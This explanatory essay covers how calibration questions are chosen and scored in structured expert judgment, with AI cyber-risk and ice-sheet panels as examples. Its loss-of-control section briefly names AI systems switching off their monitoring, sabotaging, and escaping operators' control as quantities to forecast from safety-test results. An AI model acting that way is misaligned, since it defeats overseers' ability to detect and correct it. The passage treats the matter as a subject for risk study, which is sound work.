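# Calibration questions for expert judgment on AI capabilities and risk

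## What calibration questions are for and how experts are scored on them

Researchers use calibration questions, often called seed questions, to test a panel of experts. The researchers know the true answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert answers with a range and some probabilities, and the researchers check how often the truth fell where the expert thought it would. They use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert's opinions on other questions, whose answers nobody can check.

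Scoring experts on calibration questions is part of structured expert judgment, a group of methods for treating expert opinion as data that grew out of nuclear safety studies in the 1970s. In 1988 the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers and weighting their judgments by their scores. This procedure is called the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred expert panels that have used it, in fields such as volcanology, public health, ecology and aeronautics.

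Research on AI risk relies on expert opinion at least as heavily as those fields do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that data on harm directly traceable to AI systems are scarce, so researchers ask people instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The panel judged that 18 of the 24 carry at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes another, continuing survey, which asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments)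 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports early results from that survey, in which experts disagreed widely about the speed and scale of AI's effects. No one can score their answers yet, and even when the five years are over, a single outcome will be weak evidence on whether 10 percent was a good estimate. A plain average of such a panel gives equal weight to experts whose probabilities are usually sound and those whose probabilities are usually far off, and the answers alone don't show who is in which group.

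### Target questions and calibration questions

The classical model deals with this by asking every expert two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the study exists to answer. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal case, because it could be measured in principle but not in practice. The yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks is a comparable but harder target, because it depends on what criminals and defenders decide to do. Colson and Cooke repeat a warning from the risk analyst Granger Morgan that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behavior.

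Calibration questions come from the same field as the questions of interest and ask for the same kind of quantity. Colson and Cooke give them three uses. The first is to validate the experts by checking whether each expert's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. The second is to set the weights for combining the experts' answers. The third is to compare ways of combining answers, since an analyst can score a combined answer on the calibration questions as if it came from one more expert. This comparison is useful even to someone who distrusts the weights, because it can show that equal weights did better.

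Peer ratings and citations are easier ways to decide which experts to listen to, but the evidence that Colson and Cooke review is discouraging on both. In six panels that Mark Burgman and colleagues studied, experts' ratings of their peers tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance, and weighting experts by citations produced combined answers with poor statistical accuracy.

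### How the scoring works

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose the question asks what percentage of the tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) a particular system solved. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 70 is saying there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is below 20, a 45 percent chance that it is between 20 and 40, a 45 percent chance that it is between 40 and 70, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 70. The three percentiles divide the scale into four bins whose probabilities are the same for every question, so an analyst can pool questions about different quantities.

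It takes a series of answers to refute such an expert. Colson and Cooke give a simple version of the test. An expert whose 90 percent ranges are well calibrated should expect about one true value in ten to fall outside them. If three of ten fall outside, the expert may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses with probability 0.07. That probability drops to 0.01 for four or more misses and 0.002 for five or more.

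The statistical accuracy score extends this reasoning to all four bins. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. Let N be the number of calibration questions, p_k the stated probability of bin k, and s_k the share of the true values that in fact fell into bin k. Then

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The sum is the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the stated probabilities. It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they part. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, then with many questions T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (four bins, less one because the shares must add up to 1). The score is the probability that a variable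 with this distribution is at least as large as T. It is therefore a p-value, running from 0 to 1, and it measures how easily bad luck alone could explain a mismatch this large. Independence often fails in practice, for instance when several questions depend on one common trend, and the score then comes out too harsh.

Cooke does not use the p-value to accept or reject anybody. It enters the weight as a number, together with a second number for how much the expert commits to. An expert could do well on statistical accuracy with ranges so wide as to be useless, and the information score counts against that. For each question the analyst lays down a background range, namely the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, with a tenth of its length added at either end. If r_k is the fraction of this range that the expert's bin k covers, the information on that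 question is

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

and the information score is the average over all the questions. Take a background range from 0 to 100. The expert who answered 20, 40 and 70 has bins covering 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30 of the range, and the formula gives about 0.39. A colleague who answered 35, 40 and 50 has the same median but much narrower bins in the middle, and gets about 1.45. Because the range depends on everybody's answers, these scores are comparable within a panel and not between panels.

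An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the statistical accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combination of experts has the highest product of scores on the calibration questions. The combined answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In a common variant, the analyst uses each expert's information score on that question instead of their average score across questions, so experts lose weight on questions where they give wide ranges.

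The cut-off also has a theoretical purpose. According to Colson and Cooke, it ensures that experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. This holds only for large sets of questions, and Calleo notes critics' objection that the statistical accuracy score alone does not reward honesty in this way.

### Two experts on ten questions

Suppose two experts on an AI panel each answer ten calibration questions about recent progress. For expert A, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle bins, and one falls above the 95th percentile. Expert B repeatedly underestimates the pace of progress, with counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the lowest bin to the highest. The table shows what each bin adds to T.

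| Bin | Stated probability | Expected count in ten | A's count | Added to A's T | B's count | Added to B's T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.94 | 2 | −3.24 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.94 | 3 | −2.43 |
| Above 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 | 4 | 16.64 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.89 | 10 | 12.35 |

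A's total of 0.89 corresponds to a statistical accuracy score of about 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. B's total of 12.35 corresponds to about 0.006. B's low score comes almost entirely from the top bin, which held four true values when the expected number was 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so an expert with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1, who tended to overestimate progress, would also score 0.006.

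If the two have equal information scores, B receives less than 1 percent of the weight and A receives the rest. B could gain a little by being more precise. If A had the information score of 0.39 from the benchmark example and B had the score of 1.45, B's share would rise to just under 3 percent. Any cut-off between 0.006 and 0.83 would reduce B's weight to zero.

These weights can greatly change the panel's answer to a target question. Suppose A puts a 30 percent probability on AI-enabled cyberattacks causing more than a certain amount of damage next year, and B, who tends to expect slow progress, puts 5 percent on it. Equal weights give 17.5 percent. With B at 3 percent of the weight, the panel's answer is about 29 percent, close to A's own. B's low weight comes from four surprises on ten questions, and if those questions all tracked one trend, the four surprises may be little more evidence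 than one.

Scores on real panels can differ far more than this. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing catches, recreation and water costs. Their statistical accuracy scores ran from 0.45 down to less than 0.00000001. Only two of the nine received any weight, about 65 and 35 percent. The expert with the narrowest ranges had the worst statistical accuracy, and the one with the most weight had the widest ranges. On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted combination of the experts' answers scored 0.93 for statistical accuracy, while the equally weighted combination scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar medians on the target questions, so the weights mostly affected the uncertainty, with the equally weighted 90 percent ranges a third wider on average.

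That panel was not unusual. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 on statistical accuracy. About a third scored below 0.0001. Within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so experts whose ranges keep missing the true value cannot make up for it by giving narrow ranges. In 13 of the 33 studies, the item-by-item version of the method gave all the weight to one expert, sometimes because no one else had done well, but more often because adding a second expert did not improve the combined score.

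### The assumption behind the weights

These scores measure how well experts answer questions whose answers the researchers already know or will soon know. They are relevant to the target questions only if performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions.

This assumption may not hold for expert B, whose median was too low on seven of the ten questions. On four of those, the true value was above B's 95th percentile. Whether B also underestimates cyber damage depends on why B underestimated progress. If B habitually states ranges that are too narrow, or has an outdated picture of AI development, the low weight is deserved. But B could instead have the same score as a specialist in ransomware gangs who seldom looks at benchmarks and knows a great deal about what limits the gangs' income. Colson and Cooke accept that reviewers and decision makers will reject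 the weights if they do not think the calibration questions indicate the right ability.

Tests in other fields give the assumption partial support. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, computed weights from 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on the product of the statistical accuracy and information scores. The advantage came from information, which was about double that under equal weights, while statistical accuracy was somewhat lower. Earlier tests by other researchers had conflicting results. These tests show that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others, but researchers later obtained true values for the target questions in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33. With AI, it is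 also uncertain whether good judgment about existing systems extends to systems unlike any before them.

### What recent AI risk studies have done

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as substitutes for expert panels, lists performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields. But the most detailed recent attempt to quantify an AI risk did not use it.

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI systems solved harder benchmark tasks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one of the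 models, a ransomware attack on a small company, which required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability.

The team followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first worked alone and gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay between the two extremes. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters, and afterwards gave a second and final set of estimates. Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that they also gave the experts advice on forecasting and "simple calibration exercises", because specialists in a subject may have little practice with probabilities.

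Those exercises were training and did not affect the weights. To combine the answers, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew values for all the factors from that expert's distributions. Every expert had the same chance of selection, so the result is an equally weighted average of nine opinions. To use performance weights instead, the team would have needed a set of questions with known answers, but few other changes. The team had already fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers, from which an analyst can read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and unequal weights would only change the odds of picking each expert.

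The panel's answers suggest that the weights might have mattered. Experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread for quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues had no true answers to compare against, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as might be expected if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. They note that this does not measure calibration against the truth, since the whole group might be far from it. An expert who was confident and right when the others were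 wrong would do badly on this check.

In one small test, SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that the review catches gross mistakes, but the test involved only one person and did not measure how often the expert's own ranges would contain the true values. The team also hopes to register predictions before studies that measure uplift (how much an AI system increases what a person can do) and compare them with the results.

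The problem was still open in September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, discusses estimates from language models that play the part of experts. It calls calibrating these estimates against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge", since the models' answers may be coherent and plausible without being accurate. The paper adds that groups of human experts also diverge on the same topics, so their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging the models' estimates. It describes a similar difficulty for risk models in general. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of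 the models.

The workshop's participants proposed partial remedies, including checking whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change and running trials that test single steps of a risk scenario. Jackson and colleagues also mention ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems on questions whose answers later become known. This comes close to supplying calibration questions, but they note that such projects have not yet covered the specialized technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

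## Matching the questions to the expertise the target needs

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* explains that a study usually starts by defining its target questions. The analyst then has to work out what an expert must be good at to answer them. Estimating the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, requires knowledge of both AI progress and criminals, and the ability to judge how several uncertain quantities combine. The analyst looks for facts to use as calibration questions only after this step. The obvious source is the large stock of published figures about AI, such as benchmark scores and training costs.

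Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge ("almanac") questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results do not predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, add that even questions from the right field should require experts to reason to an answer from several uncertain things, as they would for the target, rather than just recall it.

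### Domain and adjacent questions

Hanea and Nane classify calibration questions by their subject and by when the answer becomes available. Domain questions come from the target's own subject, and adjacent questions come from a closely related one. Prediction (or prospective) questions have answers that become known only after the experts have responded, while retrodiction questions are about something already settled.

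| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Analysts mostly use the two "reasonably desirable" kinds, since data on the subject that are about to be published are rare. In Hanea and Nane's example of the ideal case, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate, among other things, what percentage of children in Europe will be unvaccinated in 2030. The World Health Organization is due to publish the percentages for 2015 to 2018 in December. Questions about those percentages are domain predictions, even though those years are over, because nobody on the panel can know the figures yet.

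Hanea and Nane's second example shows how narrow a domain can be. Suppose an analyst has confidential reports on past outbreaks of Salmonella in several Dutch provinces. If the target is the number of infections in the same provinces, questions based on the reports are domain retrodictions. If the target is the number of Salmonella infections in the whole country or the European Union, they regard the same questions as adjacent because the setting is different.

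Sometimes there are no domain data. One study needed to know how the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* would affect the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*, a combination too new for anyone to have measured. The analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Each question kept one half of the target and changed the other. The same approach makes sense for new technology, for instance by asking about a familiar AI system used by new users and a new system used by familiar ones. However, it can't test how the two halves of the target interact, which may matter most.

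The labels depend on how strictly the analyst draws the boundary, and drawing it loosely can make a study's questions look better. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions with their types, so that readers can disagree with the labels.

### Targets that span several fields

When a target draws on more than one discipline, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection of questions from each. The mix can determine how much weight each expert gets. Suppose a specialist in AI progress and a specialist in cybercrime each give 90 percent ranges that contain the true value nine times in ten in their own field and six times in ten in the other's. If nine of twelve calibration questions are about AI progress and three are about crime, the AI specialist can expect about two misses and the crime specialist about four. If those misses are split evenly between too high and too low, their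 statistical accuracy scores would be about 0.92 and 0.18. With equal information scores, the AI specialist would get 83 percent of the weight. Reversing the mix would give the crime specialist 83 percent, and six questions from each field would give them equal weight.

Equal weights are still a poor result here, because each specialist is the better judge of half the problem. Hanea and Nane suggest using separate panels, each with questions from its own field, if resources allow. They admit that the boundaries between fields are often blurry and that little is known about how well experts extrapolate to adjacent fields.

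Jackson and colleagues report a lack of people with expertise in both AI development and the areas where AI could do harm, which is one reason to use separate panels for AI risk. But Murray and colleagues deliberately kept the same experts for every estimate in a risk model, reasoning that estimating some of its parameters helps with the others. A compromise is to keep one panel but score each expert separately in each field, so that an expert's weight can differ between parts of the target. This requires enough questions in every field to produce a meaningful score.

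Hanea and Nane strongly recommend consulting a couple of specialists to find and word the calibration questions, but those specialists then cannot serve on the panel. This is a small loss in a large field, but it would have been noticeable for SaferAI, whose panel had nine members.

### Why the response format matters

Hanea and Nane argue that calibration questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, because there is no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. Their evidence comes from studies of dependence, meaning how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.

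Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested 14 people, nine of them graduate students, on data about power plant emissions and air pollution in Alabama. They divided the participants into two groups of seven and scored everyone with the classical model. In one group, a single participant would have received all the weight. The researchers also compared each person's estimates of the correlations with the true ones, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The participant with all the weight had a distance of 0.88 on one set of data and 0.93 on another. Another member of that group, who would have received no weight, had a distance of 0.13 on the first set.

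Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting multivariate uncertainty*, describe a similar result from eight experts who judged how often long and heavy rainfall coincide in the Netherlands. The best experts on single quantities were not necessarily the best on dependence. Hanea and Nane call the relationship between the two skills in these studies negative, but the samples are too small to support that claim. The studies do show that a high score on single quantities does not guarantee good judgment about dependence.

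More recent work suggests that part of the difficulty is that the task is unfamiliar. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025), Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues asked seven experts how strongly the flows of the Meuse's tributaries are correlated. The experts used software that showed what a given correlation would imply and prevented impossible combinations. All seven did well. The researchers still needed a separate score for these answers, because the classical model is not suitable for scoring dependence.

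Dependence between events matters in AI risk models even when nobody asks experts about correlations. In SaferAI's cyber models, an attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found one way to move through a network may reuse it, which makes later moves more likely to succeed. They asked their experts for a single probability covering all uses of a tactic, so the experts had to account for this dependence themselves. A high score on questions about single benchmark results would be little evidence that they could do so.

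Much smaller differences in format can also change the weights. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, worked with three specialists on a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists had helped to collect all the existing data on the new test, so the ten calibration questions were about existing methods of diagnosis. Six asked for percentages, like the target questions, and four asked for a number of patients per 100,000. One specialist's answers to those four were far from the others', and that specialist received no weight. Without those four questions, their weight would have been 0.45, the highest of the three. The specialists' views moved closer together when they discussed the questions, and Williams and colleagues think the change of scale may have caused the original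 difference. Six questions are too few to show that this specialist was the best of the three, but the zero weight may have reflected trouble with the units more than ignorance of the disease.

Experts also do better with quantities in the form they normally use. Hanea and Nane warn against asking for a quantity when the experts think in terms of its inverse or a ratio of two other quantities. SaferAI's panel had to estimate attack attempts per attacker per year. A specialist who usually thinks about victims per month would have to convert, and a calibration question that also asked for attempts per attacker per year would show whether they can.

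### The yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a favorable case, since *Scalable Delphi* counts them among the most developed areas of AI risk modeling. SaferAI's estimates of attackers, attempts, success and damage each assume a given level of AI capability, so an estimate for a particular year also requires a forecast of capability. Grouped by the expertise they need, the parts of the target look like this:

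| Part of the target | Domain question | Adjacent question | What neither reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains | What share of a cybersecurity benchmark will the next version of a named AI system solve? | What share of a general programming benchmark will it solve? | Abilities beyond the hardest tasks in any benchmark |
| Step from benchmark score to attacker uplift | In a controlled trial, how many more steps of an intrusion did novices complete with AI than without it? | How much time did AI save professional programmers on a set of tasks? | What experienced criminals gain over months of attacks on defended networks |
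| Attacker behavior and defense | How many victims did ransomware gangs name publicly last quarter? | How much did card fraud fall after banks introduced a new security check? | How attackers and defenders react to each other when both have much better AI |
| Size of loss | What was the median insurance claim after a ransomware attack last year? | What was the median claim for business interruption after a fire? | An attack far more damaging than any on record |

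Questions about the pace of capability gains are the easiest to find. For example, Murray and colleagues report two results from 2025 in which different versions of Anthropic's Claude solved about 20 and 60 percent of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark. An analyst who collects whatever facts are available will end up with many questions of this kind, and the panel's weights will mostly measure skill at forecasting benchmarks.

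The step to attacker uplift is harder. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, the other benchmark SaferAI used, consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests social engineering, or deceiving people into giving access or money. Murray and colleagues still used the two benchmarks for social engineering steps, assuming they give some indication, and list this as a limitation. More questions about the same benchmarks would not help, because an analyst would need results on deception itself, such as the share of employees who clicked on AI-written phishing messages in a trial.

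Given Morgan's warning about outcomes that depend on behavior, the first thing to find out is whether anyone can predict what attackers will do. Calibration questions can help with this. If no specialist predicts the number of ransomware victims better than someone who repeats last quarter's figure with a wide range around it, there is little reason to weight specialists' judgments about attacker behavior by their scores.

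In loss data, "AI-enabled" damage can mean all the damage from attacks in which criminals used AI, or only the damage that would not have happened without it. The second meaning is closer to what a policymaker wants, but nobody can observe how much damage would have occurred without AI. The Great Lakes study had the same problem. Its calibration questions were about conditions in 2006, and government reports later provided the answers. Some of its target questions were about what those conditions would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. The calibration scores could not test how well the experts estimated those hypothetical conditions.

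Splitting the target into parts makes it possible to find close questions for most of them, but those questions don't test whether an expert understands how the parts affect each other. For example, rapid gains in capability might lead companies to spend more on defense, and an expert who judged each part well but ignored this would overestimate the total. Some of the calibration questions should therefore be about combined quantities, such as the total that victims paid to ransomware gangs in a recent year. To estimate that total, an expert has to combine judgments about the number of attacks, the share of victims who paid and the size of the payments.

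### Loss of control of an AI system

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, is a much harder target. It requires experts to judge whether future systems will be able to evade control, whether they will tend to do so, whether safeguards will catch them, and how much harm would follow.

The closest available questions are about safety tests. An analyst could ask in what share of test runs a named system switched off its monitoring, or how many acts of sabotage a monitoring system caught in an exercise. Adjacent questions could cover how long human intruders stayed undetected in company networks, or how often operators of chemical plants overrode an alarm. The best available questions for the amount of harm may be about the cost of large computer failures.

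If moving from a province to a whole country is enough to make a Salmonella question adjacent, then questions about the safety tests are adjacent too, because the target concerns more capable systems outside a test. That leaves the domain row nearly empty. Real incidents in which AI systems escaped their operators' control could fill a few places, but they are too few and too poorly documented to supply a whole set. No question in either row tests whether an expert can judge how a system would behave if it had a real chance of succeeding.

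### Targets that are probabilities of single events

Surveys of AI risk often ask for the probability of an event by a certain date. Percentile scoring doesn't apply directly to such answers. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent has given one number, and the catastrophe will either happen or not. Giving a range around 10 percent doesn't help, because nobody will ever publish a true probability to compare it with.

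One solution is to ask experts how many of the next 1,000 attacks on small companies will succeed, instead of the probability that a single attack will. That number has a true value, so experts can give percentiles for it. Hanea and Nane also suggest that experts think in frequencies when they have trouble with very small percentages and put their 5th percentile at exactly zero. This works for ransomware, which happens often, but not for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

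Counts, such as the number of serious AI incidents in a year, can also be used if they are fairly large. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert whose best estimate is that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower whole number is zero, but on a continuous scale a 5th percentile of zero implies a 5 percent chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased.

The remaining option is to ask yes-or-no questions and score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which experts get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an expert who says 30 percent gets 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The drawback is that questions about rare events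 barely distinguish between experts. If an event does not happen, an expert who said 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1 percent scores 0.000001. It would take at least hundreds of such questions to tell which of them was closer to the truth, and experts' disagreements about many catastrophic risks are over differences like this one.

Cooke's original method included a version for yes-or-no and other discrete questions, but Hanea and Nane report that few studies have used it and that it needs many more calibration questions to give reliable scores. They also advise against mixing discrete questions with questions about continuous quantities in one application of the classical model. A panel estimating both the yearly damage from cyberattacks and the probability of losing control of an AI system would therefore need two sets of calibration questions and two sets of weights.

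## How studies of ice sheets, eruptions and new pathogens chose their questions

Experts in other fields have also had to judge targets that few calibration questions closely resemble. Glaciologists have had to judge how fast Antarctica could lose ice in a warmer climate, and ecologists have had to judge how a fish would affect a lake it has not yet reached. Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that a problem is suitable for expert judgment only if scientists have made relevant measurements. If the target is a substance's toxicity in people, for example, an analyst can ask about measurements in other species.

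### The first ice sheet panel

The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets' contribution to sea level is the ice they lose through surface melting (runoff) and flow into the sea (discharge), minus what they gain from snowfall (accumulation). Discharge is the part that could change abruptly. Large areas of West Antarctica's ice rest on rock below sea level, held back by floating ice shelves. If a warming ocean weakens the shelves, the ice behind them could start to retreat irreversibly. Nobody has observed this happen to a whole ice sheet, and continent-wide measurements began only in 1992.

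Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, asked experts how much each ice sheet would be adding to sea level per year by 2100. They invited 26 leading specialists in 2010, and 14 answered. In 2012, 13 of those 14 answered the same questions again without looking at their earlier replies. From the weighted answers, Bamber and Aspinall calculated that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 cm by 2100, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 84 cm.

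The weights came from only four calibration questions, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledge that more would have been desirable. For one question, experts estimated the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square meter. Climatic balance is roughly the snow a glacier gains minus the ice it loses to melting. An expert in Antarctic ice would probably not know the figure but could estimate it from Iceland's climate and the behavior of similar glaciers.

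The Icelandic question involves the same physics as accumulation and runoff, two of the three parts of the target. But climatic balance leaves out the flow of ice into the sea, the part that matters most for a collapse in West Antarctica. So an expert could do well on this question and still have poor judgment about ice shelves.

The weights had a large effect on a question about causes. Bamber and Aspinall asked how likely it was that the recent loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica was a long-term trend rather than a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the panel's average answer was about 60 percent in both years. With performance weights, it was 34 percent in 2010 and 50 percent in 2012, so the panel no longer leaned towards a trend. This shift came from how the experts performed on four questions with measured answers, but an expert can predict a measurement without knowing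 its cause.

### Critics of the first panel

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the upper estimate of 84 cm depended heavily on a few experts who gave very high values for Antarctica and happened to receive high weights. They reanalyzed the answers with a method that treats all experts equally and got 53 cm.

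The weights alone may not have added the 31 cm, because de Vries and van de Wal also combined the answers differently. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that the critics had in effect averaged the experts' percentiles, not their probabilities. Averaging percentiles gives little probability to any outcome that even one expert considers very unlikely, so it tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Bamber and his colleagues tested this on the calibration questions of 33 studies, and in 18 of them the averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy score below 0.05.

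The experts had estimated yearly rates in 2100, which Bamber and Aspinall had to convert into a total rise over the century. De Vries and van de Wal found that the upper estimate of this total could be from 70 to about 120 cm, depending on the shape of the probability curve fitted to the experts' three percentiles. They recommended asking experts directly for the quantity of interest.

In *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal pointed out that only five of the 13 experts received more than negligible weight, and called for a discussion of whether five people can represent a field. They also noted that, according to the original study's supplement, experts' ratings of their own expertise on the calibration questions were unrelated to their weights. This is a reason not to replace calibration questions with self-ratings, but it doesn't show that the weights identified the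 best judges of Antarctica's future. Neither side examined whether the four questions were relevant to a collapse. The critics said they did not want to question the validity of performance weighting itself.

### The second ice sheet panel

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with more experts, more questions and a longer horizon. In early 2018 they held two-day workshops with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. The experts estimated accumulation, runoff and discharge for each ice sheet in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, assuming that warming would level off at either 2 or 5 degrees Celsius. Fixing the temperature meant that they did not also have to forecast the climate.

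This time there were 16 calibration questions. The experts' briefing note allows for "unfamiliar intersections of past data or literature" as well as upcoming measurements, and gives the Icelandic question as an example. The researchers published the full list in a data repository at the University of Bristol. All the answers had to come from existing or imminent measurements. The satellite record covered only about 25 years, and no ice sheet collapsed during that time, so the record could not be used to test judgment about collapse directly.

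In their supplement, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues give scores for 20 experts, leaving out two others who had misunderstood part of the task. Statistical accuracy ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. The standard cut-off would have given all the weight to two people. The researchers chose a lower cut-off of 0.01 to represent a wider range of views. This gave weight to eight experts, though the two best still had 58 percent of the total.

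On the calibration questions, all eight experts together scored almost as well as the best two: the product of statistical accuracy and information was 0.48 for the eight and 0.49 for the two. But the two groups gave very different estimates for some of the targets. For East Antarctica in 2300, with 5 degrees of warming, the 95th percentile was 498 cm for the eight experts and 122 cm for the two. The 122 cm figure ignores dependence between processes, but the American panel's own best-scoring combination, which includes it, gave only 105 cm. Sixteen questions about measured quantities therefore barely separated groups whose 95th percentiles for the largest ice sheet differed by a factor of four.

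The decision to give some experts no weight also mattered more than the exact weights of the rest. With 5 degrees of warming, the median contribution by 2100 was 81 cm when all 20 experts were weighted equally and 46 cm when only the eight were included, with equal weights. Giving those eight unequal weights lowered it only to 43 cm. (These figures leave out a small baseline amount that the published results include, and the 81 cm figure assumes that the ice sheets behave independently.) Critics thought that the weights had raised the first panel's upper estimate, whereas the weights in the second panel considerably lowered the central estimate. Calibration questions don't push estimates in a predictable direction, so an analyst can't correct for a poor set by assuming that it makes the panel too alarmed or too complacent.

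### What the scores did not reveal

Bamber and colleagues tested how much their results depended on any single question by removing the questions one at a time. The statistical accuracy of the combined answer was 0.63 with all 16 questions and stayed between 0.29 and 0.66 with any one removed. They call the scores "extremely robust". The test shows that no one question decided the result, but not how the result would have changed with a different kind of question, such as 16 questions about sudden changes in glacier flow.

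Calibration questions could have covered the process that experts disagree about by asking about events much smaller than the loss of an ice sheet. For example, Jakobshavn Isbrae, a large glacier in Greenland, doubled its speed in the late 1990s. Questions could ask how much particular glaciers sped up after losing the floating ice in front of them, or how far they retreated in the following five years. Geological evidence of past sea levels is another possible source of questions, although the true values are themselves uncertain.

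The experts did disagree about what caused recent changes in the ice sheets. The researchers asked all 22 whether the changes in each sheet were mostly due to natural variability or to external forcing, such as warming caused by people, and let them divide their answer between the two. For Greenland, the answers added up to 19.2 for external forcing and 2.8 for natural variability. For West Antarctica, they were almost evenly split, at 10.8 and 11.2. Experts on either side could predict next year's ice loss equally well by extending the recent trend.

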